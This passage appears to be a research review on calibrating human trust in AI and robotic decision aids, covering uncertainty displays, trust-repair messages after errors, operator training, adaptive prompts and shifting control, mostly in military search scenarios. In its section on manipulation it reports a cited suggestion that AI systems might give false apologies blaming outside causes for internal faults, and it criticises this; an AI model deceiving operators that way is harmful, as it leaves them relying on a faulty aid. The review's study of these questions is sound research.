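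Tomsett and colleagues cite research that found people make fewer such errors when they are given frequencies instead of probabilities. A display could therefore report that about 16 of the last 100 alarms were real.

That figure is easy to use but goes out of date when threats become more or less common. If 10% of bags contained a threat, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A unit that moves from a quiet district to a dangerous one would need new predictive values, even if the detector worked as before.

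More detailed uncertainty information does not necessarily prevent misreading. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking it word by word made people agree with the model more without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations between items in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking the answers independently.

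### Warnings under time pressure

A hurried operator may have no time to read a warning. Du and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can still use some information under time pressure. Each trial lasted ten seconds and students had two tasks, but the predictive values still changed their behaviour. However, the students had learned these values beforehand, and the values stayed the same for 50 trials. Reading a new number for each building is harder. In the uncrewed-vehicle study by Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence varied from case to case, and students with 25 seconds per mission responded to the labels without becoming more accurate overall. Neither study compared short deadlines with long ones, so they cannot show how much time pressure reduces a warning's effect.

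Designers can also make the warning unnecessary by having the aid withhold its answer when confidence is low. LaRocco and colleagues recommend this for cases outside an aid's experience, since an operator cannot defer to a recommendation they have not seen. The operator must then judge the building unaided, which with Aid B would happen for 200 buildings in every 1,000. Withholding also does not help when the aid is confident and wrong.

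### Undertrust

Telling people about an aid's uncertainty can make them reject advice they should accept. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often.

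But people also rejected more correct advice. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 in the first experiment to 4.4 in the second, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. People had reason to discount its confidence figures, but they seem to have doubted its answers too. The warnings and feedback did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

People given the same support with the well-calibrated AI did not lose trust significantly, so the distrust came from learning that the figures were wrong rather than from openness about uncertainty. Stating uncertainty honestly might even limit the loss of trust after a later mistake, which is one reason researchers have tested advice labelled "70% certainty" in a simulated house search.

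Some underuse also occurs without any such warning. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments in which 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. Participants tended to follow highly reliable forecasts less than they should have, although they reported high trust in them.

If engineers know an aid's figures are wrong, correcting them before display should work better than warning the operator. In the invented record above, the aid could display 94% instead of 98% and 80% instead of 70%. The operator would then have accurate figures and no reason to suspect they were exaggerated. The correction would apply only in conditions like those in the record, so an operator facing thicker walls or a new camouflage pattern would still need a warning.

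## Repairing trust with apologies, explanations and promises

A trust violation is an event that lowers a person's trust in an agent, such as an error or an unexplained action. Trust repair is anything that people or the agent say or do afterwards to restore trust. Suppose the aid in the building search reports "clear" and the team then finds someone inside. The aid's next message could include an apology, an explanation of the cause or notice of a change to its software. Any of these might raise the operator's trust, but only some would help the operator predict whether the next report will be correct.

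### What each message could change

*A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) describes four kinds of message for repairing trust that researchers have borrowed from human relationships: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) adds a fifth, an announcement that the model has been updated.

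| Message | Example after a wrong "clear" | What the operator might come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I am sorry for the danger" | The aid regrets the error and values the team's safety |
| Denial | "My scan was right, so something else went wrong" | The aid did not cause the error |
| Explanation | "Steam blocked the infrared camera" | The error had a specific cause, which may be absent next time |
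| Promise | "I will do better in the next building" | The aid will behave differently |
| Announced model update | "Engineers have updated the detection software" | The system that made the error has changed |

Most errors by a decision aid are failures of ability. An expression of regret mainly concerns integrity and benevolence, so it may restore trust without giving the operator any information about the aid's ability. An explanation can raise or lower trust, depending on the cause of the error. For example, an error caused by steam in one kitchen is unlikely to recur in the next building, but an error caused by a broken camera will.

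Esterwood and Robert's review covered 22 studies of physical robots, and the results were mixed for every kind of message. Apologies repaired trust in three studies, made no difference in two and damaged trust in one. Explanations repaired trust in one study and failed in five. Denials and promises each worked in one study and failed in another. Explanations worked less well after more severe violations, and findings conflicted on how much their timing mattered. The studies used different tasks and errors, so these counts cannot show which message is best.

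### The house-search experiment

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested an apology in a task similar to the building search. They recruited 64 civilians aged 18 to 30, about half of them men, through social media and survey sites. They also recruited 65 military personnel, all men aged 20 to 49, through the Ministry of Defence.

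The pandemic prevented the researchers from using virtual reality headsets, so participants watched videos online. Each video showed a search of an abandoned three-storey house from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead, and at the start of each floor it reported whether it had detected danger.

On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, such as a laser trap. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then met either a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which did not explode. Half of the participants then heard the drone attribute the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and add, "I am sorry this put you in danger." The other half heard no explanation or apology. On the third floor, the drone again reported "clear", and participants rated their trust before they learned whether it was right.

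Every participant watched two house searches, each with a different drone. One drone stated its certainty with each report (80% for the first, 70% for the wrong one and 75% for the last). The other gave the same advice without percentages. Participants rated their trust on a 6-point scale three times in each house.

| Average trust | Civilians | Military personnel |
|---|---|---|
| After the correct warning | 4.45 | 4.19 |
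| After the missed danger | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the third report | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 33% | 49% |

Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after the error if the drone apologised and by 0.34 if it did not. Among military participants, the apology had no significant effect on recovery, although their trust recovered more overall than civilians' did.

The drone that stated its certainty as a percentage received higher average ratings from both civilians (3.62 against 3.36) and military participants (3.54 against 3.35). Civilians trusted the two drones equally before the error, but afterwards their rating was 0.43 points higher for the drone that gave percentages. The percentages did not significantly reduce the fall in trust among military participants.

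It is reasonable for trust to fall less after an error if the drone had reported "70% certainty". If that figure is accurate, the drone will be wrong in about 3 of every 10 such reports, so one error doesn't suggest a fault. A plain "clear" lets people assume the drone is nearly always right. But participants saw the outcomes of only two reports from each drone, far too few to check whether its percentages were accurate.

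The effect of the apology is harder to justify. The message identified a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection, and nothing indicated that anyone had fixed the problem before the third floor, so a person who took the explanation seriously had reason to doubt the next "clear". The message showed that the drone could recognise its own error, which has some value, but gave no evidence that it would avoid another.

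### Whether soldiers react differently to apologies

Kox and colleagues suggest that the apology may have failed among military participants because it broke with military custom. In a debriefing, a few participants said that "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation" would be normal, but "I am sorry" would be unusual. Alternatively, the message may have drawn attention back to the error.

The study cannot test either idea, because the apology always combined regret with an explanation. In a 2021 experiment by Kox and others, with civilians and a similar error, the combination repaired trust best, and regret seemed to make a difference. Removing "I am sorry" would weaken the message if soldiers react the same way, but improve it if the account based on military custom is right.

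It is also uncertain whether the apology affected the two groups differently. Kox and colleagues analysed them separately and did not test whether the effect was larger among civilians. Even when an effect is the same in two groups, it can easily be significant in one and not the other by chance.

In the published results, the apology added 0.46 points to the recovery in trust among civilians, with a standard error of about 0.2. If the apology had exactly the same effect on military participants and the second study was equally precise, that study would still miss the effect almost four times in ten.

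The groups also differed in age and sex, so even a clear difference would not show that military culture was the cause. A better test would give soldiers and comparable civilians several messages, including "I misjudged the situation", and compare the effects directly.

### Announced updates in AI-assisted decisions

Pareek and colleagues compared messages while keeping the AI's accuracy the same for everyone. Their 300 online participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified pictures. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as circles or horses, so people could easily spot an error. Others showed invented shapes or obscure animals such as the kakapo, so people could do little better than guess.

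The AI was right in 8 of the first 10 cases, 2 of the next 10 and 8 of the last 10. Before the last 10, participants received an apology, a denial, a promise, an announcement that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. Nobody told them whether the AI's answers were right. After each set of 10, they rated their trust on a 7-point scale.

The table shows the difference in final trust between people who read each message and people who read none, adjusted for earlier trust. Some figures combine the differences that Pareek and colleagues report between pairs of messages.

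| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update announcement worked significantly better than silence, a promise or a denial. The apology worked significantly better than a denial, but the paper reports no significant advantage over silence. Some participants thought an AI could not mean an apology or a promise, and some thought the denial was deceptive because they had seen the errors themselves.

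People who read about the update ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although it was no more accurate than it had been then. The announcement came before a real improvement in accuracy, from 20% to 80%, so some increase in trust was appropriate. But everyone saw the same improvement, including those who read nothing. The experiment had no condition in which the AI announced an update and remained 20% accurate, so it could not show how long people would believe a false announcement.

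Participants did pay attention to performance. The odds that they would accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. After a real update, operators could likewise test the aid on buildings whose contents they already know, but the results would mislead them if the aid were much better or worse on those buildings than on new ones.

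### Messages after repeated errors

An apology may become less effective if the aid keeps making mistakes. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested trust-repair messages after three violations by a robot. According to the summary by Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *When Robots Say No*, no message fully restored trust or people's view of the robot's integrity. Webb and colleagues note that the robot's continuing errors may have left too little time for trust to recover between them.

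*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a related experiment on why the same message works on some people and not others. The researchers recruited 400 online workers to check boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. One group saw no errors. For the other groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of 10 attempts. After each error, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group.

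Before the task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of having experiences such as emotions. The higher they rated this capacity, the better an apology protected their trust, and this link was significantly stronger with an apology than with silence. Denials showed a similar pattern, but the difference from silence was not statistically clear. Promises worked no better among people who attributed feelings to the robot. Beliefs about the robot's ability to plan and act intentionally made no detectable difference to how well any message worked.

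Esterwood and Robert found no clear sign that the messages lost their effect between the first and third errors, which seems to conflict with the idea that people stop listening. They suggest that people who believe a robot has feelings may keep accepting its apologies. But the robot picked the right box 7 times in 10 whether or not participants thought it could feel regret.

A promise to do better leads people to expect improvement, and another error violates that expectation. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, the 2026 study of repeated robot failures, cites an experiment by Nesset and others in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and failed again than when it had said nothing. It also cites work by Karli and others in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. These results could both hold, since a promise may help until the robot breaks it.

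The 2026 study's own experiment tested whether acknowledging a failure helps. Its 54 participants, mostly students and university staff, assembled puzzles with a robot that failed in three of the six rounds by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to pick one up. The robot then ignored the failure, apologised because "something might have gone wrong", or correctly named the problem and apologised. When it named the problem, it also corrected misplaced and dropped pieces.

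After the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it gave a vague apology or a correct diagnosis and repair than if it said nothing. Neither response made a significant difference after the robot froze. The vague apology did about as well as the diagnosis and repair, although the diagnosis and repair gave people much better evidence that the robot could deal with its errors. The study was small, so it may have missed a difference.

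According to the abstract, repeating the same failure damaged ratings less than a series of different failures. The analysis does not support this for trust (p = 0.36), and only 18 participants saw the same failure three times. Engineers have good reason to treat the two patterns differently, because a recurring failure may have one cause they can fix.

### Errors by an AI and by a human expert

People may forgive an AI less readily than a human adviser for the same mistake. *Apologizing artificial intelligence* reports two experiments on this, according to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. Participants received accurate advice from an AI or a human expert, saw the adviser make a large error, and then read either an apology or nothing. They estimated people's weight in one task and rated attractiveness in the other.

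According to the summary, participants' reliance on advice, measured by the weight they gave it, fell further after an AI erred and apologized than after a human did. Their stated confidence did not show this difference. Reliance on the AI fell more when the task was estimating weight, which people may expect a machine to do well. A simple apology by the AI repaired neither reliance nor confidence.

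The summary also reports that reliance on the AI for weight estimates recovered more when its apology blamed an outside cause, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received, than when it admitted a limitation of its own. Webb and colleagues cite a similar result from a robot navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, in which blaming an external cause worked best.

Other studies support accepting blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, found that participants thought AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors.

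How human the agent seems may explain part of the disagreement. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested 193 people in an investment game in which an AI gave bad advice and then apologised. As Pareek and colleagues describe the results, accepting blame worked better for a human-like agent, while blaming an external cause worked better for a machine-like one. People may assume that a person can learn from a mistake but that a machine's ability is fixed.

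For an operator, however, the two kinds of blame may mean the same thing in practice. Whether the message is "the software does not support this type of wall" or "the software received no images of this type of wall," the operator can expect errors in the next building with such a wall. If reliance recovers after the second message but not the first, people are basing it on what gets blamed when they should base it on whether the error will recur.

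### When an explanation takes time to work

An agent can also lose trust by making a decision that the operator dislikes but would support with more information. Webb and colleagues tested this in a computer game in which 38 adults fought fires alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a player's request for help because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned to help after 30 seconds.

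| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after it | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| At the end of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to prevent the immediate loss of trust, but trust then returned almost to its original level. If trust had been measured only once, just after the message, the explanation would have appeared to fail. This result differs from that of the experiment with the four-legged robot, where an explanation kept trust stable from the moment the robot left its route. A robot that refuses a direct request may cause annoyance that an explanation cannot remove immediately.

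"I'm busy" is a curt reply, so part of the difference may come from its tone. With 19 people in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain. But the recovery in trust was appropriate in this game, because the robot had made a defensible choice and knowing the reason gave players better grounds for trusting it.

### The objection that repair messages manipulate

Several of these results support the objection that repair messages restore trust without improving performance. In Pareek and colleagues' study, participants trusted equally accurate AIs to different degrees depending on one message. In the warehouse study, an apology worked better on people who believed the robot had feelings. In the house-search study, civilians regained trust after hearing about a fault that nobody had fixed.

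Esterwood and Robert point out that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of emotion, but that this may be deceptive. They also warn that an effective message may win undeserved trust for a robot that cannot do better. Kureha, who examines whether designers should make robots apologise, argues that robots cannot yet take responsibility for their behaviour. An apology from an aid could also draw attention away from the engineers who built it or the commander who chose to use it.

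OwnYourAI's summary reports that false apologies, which blame an outside cause for an internal fault, might be permissible in some settings, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm. That would be a poor rule for a military aid, because an operator who believes that a passing radio signal caused an error will keep using the aid in conditions where its software fails.

The objection applies more to some messages than to others. An accurate explanation can show that a failure was limited to one camera, or that a refusal was justified. An acknowledgement can show that the robot detects its own errors, so the operator does not have to find them all. These messages change trust by supplying evidence, and sometimes they should lower trust. A designer who withheld every explanation that lowered trust would be choosing messages to persuade the operator.

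Silence can also mislead: if an operator abandons an accurate aid after one visible error, withholding the aid's record leaves a false impression uncorrected. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral thesis on how trust breaks down and recovers, Kox (2025) therefore aims for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

### When repair is warranted

Repair is warranted when trust has fallen below the level that the aid's record justifies, which can happen after a real error. Suppose the aid has assessed 180 of 200 buildings correctly and then gets the next one wrong. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%. An operator who is right 70% of the time and now ignores the aid would make about 20 fewer correct decisions per 100 buildings than by following it.

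The operator in the earlier Beta model example could easily make this mistake. One failure lowered that operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.62, below the 0.70 that would represent their own accuracy. Later successes could restore trust, but only if the operator sees them. The aid could display its record, including the latest error, as "right in 180 of 201 buildings". This gives the operator a reason to keep using it that doesn't depend on believing anything about the aid's feelings.

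A different response is appropriate if the error reveals a weakness. Suppose engineers find that the aid is right in only 50% of buildings with thick walls, and the operator is still right in 70% of them. The operator should then rely on their own judgement in those buildings and keep using the aid elsewhere. A useful message would identify the affected buildings, because restoring trust in general would cause harm.

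Operators also need evidence that an announced update worked. Suppose the aid would be right in 90% of thick-walled buildings if the update worked and 50% if it did not. An operator who is right in 70% of them without the aid should follow it only if the update is more likely than not to have worked. The operator could first test the aid on five thick-walled buildings whose contents they know. Five correct answers in a row would be about 19 times as likely if the update worked as if it did not (0.9⁵ ÷ 0.5⁵ ≈ 19). If the chance that the update worked was 50% before the test, it would rise to about 95%.

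Failing to detect even one person might be serious enough to justify suspending a very accurate aid while engineers check whether the same fault affects every unit. Lower reliance would be a sensible precaution during that check, and an apology that persuaded operators to resume using the aid early would undermine it.

### Reliance after the message

Few studies show whether repair messages lead to better decisions. In the 2022 review, 19 of the 22 studies measured trust or related behaviour such as compliance, and only 2 measured performance. Participants in the house search watched videos and never chose whether to follow the drone. Webb and colleagues' players had to use the robot for some fires, whether or not they trusted it. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people accepted each answer, but used a questionnaire to compare the messages.

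The experiments that OwnYourAI summarises measured reliance through the weight of advice. But this measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, so an apology could raise it while leading people to accept more wrong recommendations.

A more useful experiment would give participants both right and wrong advice after the repair message and measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Researchers could also vary whether the fault had really been fixed. A message that improves calibration should increase reliance on the repaired aid more than on the faulty one, while a message that only persuades would increase reliance on both equally.

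## Training, prompts and changes of authority

Several ways to correct operators' trust don't depend on the agent's own account of its failure, which may be mistaken, as an apology or explanation does. Training can prepare operators for failures, and software can prompt them when conditions change. A team can also require operators to judge a case before they see the agent's advice, or change which decisions the agent makes.

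### Training before the mission

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training in 30 three-member teams that flew a simulated drone. Two participants in each team acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a person in another room following a script. The 60 participants were aged 18 to 33 and came from a university and the surrounding area.

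To photograph a target, the team had to exchange text messages about the route, the drone's speed and height, and the camera settings. Everyone learned the controls and the order of these messages, then flew a practice mission.

| Training | What participants also learned | The pilot in the practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing relevant | Waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting missing information |
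| Coordination | What information each teammate had, and to share it | Waited only 20 seconds |
| Trust calibration | That the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence | Replied late, and a researcher told participants to resend the message |

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Some were failures of the pilot, which misunderstood messages, used the wrong speed and height, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Others were equipment failures, such as blank screens, missing flight data or a broken message link.

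| Result compared with control training | Coordination training | Trust calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No significant difference |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher | No significant difference |
| Information volunteered per request | More | No significant difference |
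| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |

Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust calibration training to help with pilot failures. They suggest that teammates could help a confused pilot mainly by continuing to send it information, which coordination training had encouraged. Equipment failures required teams to find new routes for information, which they had not practised in either type of training. Trust calibration training had little chance to improve decisions because participants could not take control of the drone from the pilot.

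It is also unclear how well calibrated the trust was, because the experiment did not measure how much trust the pilot deserved. After trust calibration training, trust ratings stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, as one would expect of people who knew failures were coming. But a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity found no significant difference.

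Other experiments have also changed trust without improving performance. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on research for the US Air Force between 2015 and 2019, describes a four-drone study like the one de Visser and colleagues discuss. Knowing each drone's accuracy and receiving feedback helped the study's 161 students calibrate their trust but did not improve their performance.

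Shaw also reports two experiments with a missile-defence game, each with 60 participants. In the first, describing a partner as a teammate instead of a tool raised trust but not scores. In the second, participants who set goals and clarified roles with their partner beforehand trusted their partner more and scored higher than those who had played an unrelated cooperative game. Practising how to work together may therefore improve performance more than learning how far to trust a partner.

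### Estimating trust and trustworthiness during a mission

Training cannot anticipate every change in conditions. Adaptive support tries to correct trust during the mission, in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the operator trusts the system.
2. Estimate how well the system will perform in the present situation.
3. Check whether the two estimates match.
4. If they do not, prompt the operator or change the display.

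*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a project that attempted this for air combat. In a virtual-reality cockpit, software flew the aircraft during a dogfight while the pilot handled other tasks and could take over at any time. The first planned step was to estimate the pilot's trust from heart rate, skin response, eye movements and behaviour such as taking over.

Studies disagree about how well software can infer trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried several methods based on people's interactions with an AI, but none accurately identified moments of low or high trust. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, trained a neural network that predicted trust ratings with a typical error of about 2 points out of 100. But their participants saw their previous and average ratings each time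 they gave a new one, which probably kept the ratings steady and easy to predict. The network's inputs also included whether the AI had been right, which is often unknown in the field.

For the second step, Taylor's project planned to have a separate program judge the autopilot from its record in similar situations. The cockpit would display an estimate, such as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. It would probably have to combine an outside assessment with the autopilot's own. Different autopilots supply different data, so a display designed for one may not work with another.

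Warmsley and colleagues added a second network to an image classifier to predict whether the classifier's answer was right, and used the prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. In a first round with eight participants, trust was about 34% higher than with a version that used ordinary confidence scores, although both versions were 80% accurate. The higher trust was reasonable if the requests for help were better timed. But the pictures showed objects that people could easily name, such as trucks and deer. An operator who struggles with the same thermal images as the aid would be less able to help.

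Software can also estimate reliability by comparing sources. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) proposes headsets that keep a running reliability score for each AI or sensor, based on whether other sources confirm or contradict it. A conflict would prompt the user to check the information or override the score. The system would need to account for shared errors, because two drones with the same blind spot would confirm each other's mistakes and both receive higher scores.

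### Prompts that change reliance

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a way to detect a mismatch between trust and reliability without measuring trust directly. A person who lets an aid do a task presumably thinks it will do better than they would, so the software needs to know only which of the two is more accurate under present conditions. In the building search, it would detect overtrust if smoke cut the aid's accuracy to 60% and an operator who is right 70% of the time kept accepting its answers. It would not detect overtrust in an operator who thought a 90% accurate aid was right 99% of the time, because relying on the aid is the better choice at either accuracy.

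An online experiment tested the method with a simulated drone that photographed roads. At each stop, participants chose whether to look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, and an indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants had read that people were right 75% of the time on average. The software issued a prompt if someone relied on the drone in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two stops. Of the 194 participants, 116 completed enough inspections to be included.

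| Prompt | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people did not significantly change how often they relied on the drone, even though they could hear the storm and see the indicator fall. Every group that received prompts inspected by hand more often during the storm than before it, but only the group that received the written message did so significantly more than the group without prompts. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the person's choice, whereas the other prompts were general warnings.

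The written message probably improved accuracy, although the differences between the five groups were not significant. When people inspected by hand in the storm, they were right about 86% of the time. Given how often each group inspected by hand, the expected accuracy is 58% without a prompt and 73% with the written message, close to the observed results.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which tested a system that tracks trust and reliability, also found that a constant warning had almost no effect. Users did not adjust their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance declined. The researchers chose when to issue other prompts instead of assigning them at random, so the test cannot show how well those prompts worked.

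Okamura and Yamada tested only overtrust, and their software always had correct information that the storm had made the drone worse. If the software rated a good aid too low, the same message could lead operators to stop relying on it. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an algorithm that uses past results to learn when a person should trust an AI. The algorithm improved results on data from earlier studies, but the researchers have not yet tested how live users respond to it.

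The autopilot in Taylor's project reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow, so the display had to smooth the changes, which delays warnings. If the chance of winning suddenly fell from 75% to 30%, a display that averaged the last five seconds would still show 57% two seconds later.

Pilots found it useful to have an indicator of whether the autopilot was winning or losing, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Taylor also warned that a poor display could lower trust in an autopilot that was flying well. These lessons come from early feedback, not measurements of reliance.

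Srinivasan and Thomason tested prompts that changed with participants' trust in the AI, which participants reported after every case. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote both kinds of explanation. The participants were online volunteers answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Their accuracy rose by 10% to 19% at moments of low trust and by 8% to 20% at moments of high trust. Showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm.

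### Judging before seeing the advice

A simpler safeguard is to have operators record their own judgement before the aid's answer appears. They then have to study the thermal image without knowing that the aid reports "clear", and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

Judging first does not entirely prevent overreliance. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the doctors judged first but still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Judging first may also make people defend their answers, which could be one reason the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies so often rejected a more accurate AI's advice. These studies cannot show whether seeing the advice first would have been better or worse, because everyone in them judged first.

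The main drawback is the time required. Suppose the operator's first judgement takes one minute and is right 70% of the time, independently of the aid. Whenever the operator and the aid disagree, checking a second sensor takes five minutes and shows which is right. An overlooked error again wastes 60 minutes.

| When the operator judges first | Disagreements | Aid's errors caught | Time spent | Time saved by catching errors |
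|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 buildings, with a 90% accurate aid | 340 | 70 | 2,700 minutes | 4,200 minutes |
| All 1,000 buildings, with a 99% accurate aid | 304 | 7 | 2,520 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Only the 200 buildings that Aid B marks 54% | 97 | 64 | 684 minutes | 3,864 minutes |

Aid B, from the earlier example, is 90% accurate overall and marks its doubtful answers. Operators who judge first only in the 200 cases it marks as doubtful catch almost as many errors as they would by judging first in all 1,000, in about a quarter of the time, but they miss the aid's confident errors.

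A short pause may be even easier to implement. On the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer, which reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

### Handing over and taking back control

A team can also change who makes the decision. The aid can hand the decision about a doubtful building to the operator, or the operator can take back all decisions while smoke fills the street. A commander could also narrow the aid's task so that it still suggests which building to search first but no longer declares buildings clear.

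People may take back more control from automation than they should when the stakes are high. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 participants each defended one zone against enemy aircraft while an automated partner defended another. Participants started with $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 if they performed badly. Those with more at stake intervened more often in the partner's zone but did not score significantly higher, and Shaw concludes that they may have relied on the partner too little.

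The scoring rules determined when intervening made sense. A high-value enemy in the partner's zone was worth 50 points if the partner destroyed it, 30 if the participant did, and −30 if it got through. Leaving the enemy to the partner was therefore worth 80*q* − 30 points on average, where *q* is the partner's chance of destroying it. A participant who was sure to hit the enemy should have stepped in only if *q* was below 75%. The group with more at stake also let fewer enemies through, so some of their interventions may have been justified.

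Transferring control also takes time and attention. Participants in Warmsley and colleagues' study had five seconds to decide whether to help, which may be long enough to assess a picture of a truck. A pilot who has been busy with other tasks may need longer to understand the fight before taking over.

### Enough trust for the mission

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams seek enough trust for the task, or "satisficing" trust, instead of restoring all that was lost. If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, or give a human more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot.

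If sending a team unprepared into an occupied building is nine times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the operator should act on the aid's report of "clear" only if they are at least 90% sure it is right. Much lower trust might be enough to let the aid choose which building to search first, because a poor choice risks losing only a few minutes. An operator whose trust has fallen to 75% could keep using the aid to choose the search order without any trust repair.

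Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission who decides what, and when control should change. A slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close human control. During the mission, software would track trust and suggest a response when trust no longer met the mission's needs. Afterwards, the team would examine whether other responses would have worked better.

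However, a task may require more trust than the aid deserves, and raising the operator's trust to that level would make them overtrust the aid. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including warnings that lower trust. The table shows how the right response depends on how much trust the operator has, how much the task requires and how much the aid deserves.

| Operator's trust | Trust the aid deserves | Trust the task requires | Sensible response |
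|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Show the operator the aid's record |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Give the decision to a person or narrow the aid's task |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Do the same, and warn the operator |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Carry on |

Researchers have tested only parts of the proposal. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, asked 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a room for gas leaks with two robots, which researchers secretly steered. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. These participants trusted the robots less at the end and took about two minutes longer to finish. But they completed about as many joint tasks as the others (4.4 compared with 4.9 on average), which suggests that their lower trust was still enough for this harmless task. In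 interviews, some said their trust had partly recovered, one of them to "half trust".

In the same experiment, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements synchronised with those of a nearby robot, which may offer a way to track trust (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024, *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*). But participants rated their trust only before and after the search, so the result does not show that movement can reveal a loss of trust as it happens.

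The proposal's central idea, changing control when trust falls or the task becomes riskier, is still untested. A test would need to compare teams that change control this way with teams that keep it fixed, and measure their decisions as well as their trust.

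## Evidence from military systems in use

In experiments, researchers control how often an aid fails and know the correct answer to each task. Armed forces can seldom do either with systems in use, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews, accident inquiries, exercises and journalists' sources. This evidence can explain how people came to rely on a system, but it seldom shows how often their reliance was justified.

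### A system that acts when the pilot does not

Pilots who black out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force attributed about a quarter of its F-16 losses, and three quarters of its F-16 pilot deaths, to such crashes. In 2014, it began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

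The system repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. It also calculates an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. If waiting any longer would bring that recovery too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs the recovery. The pilot can override the system.

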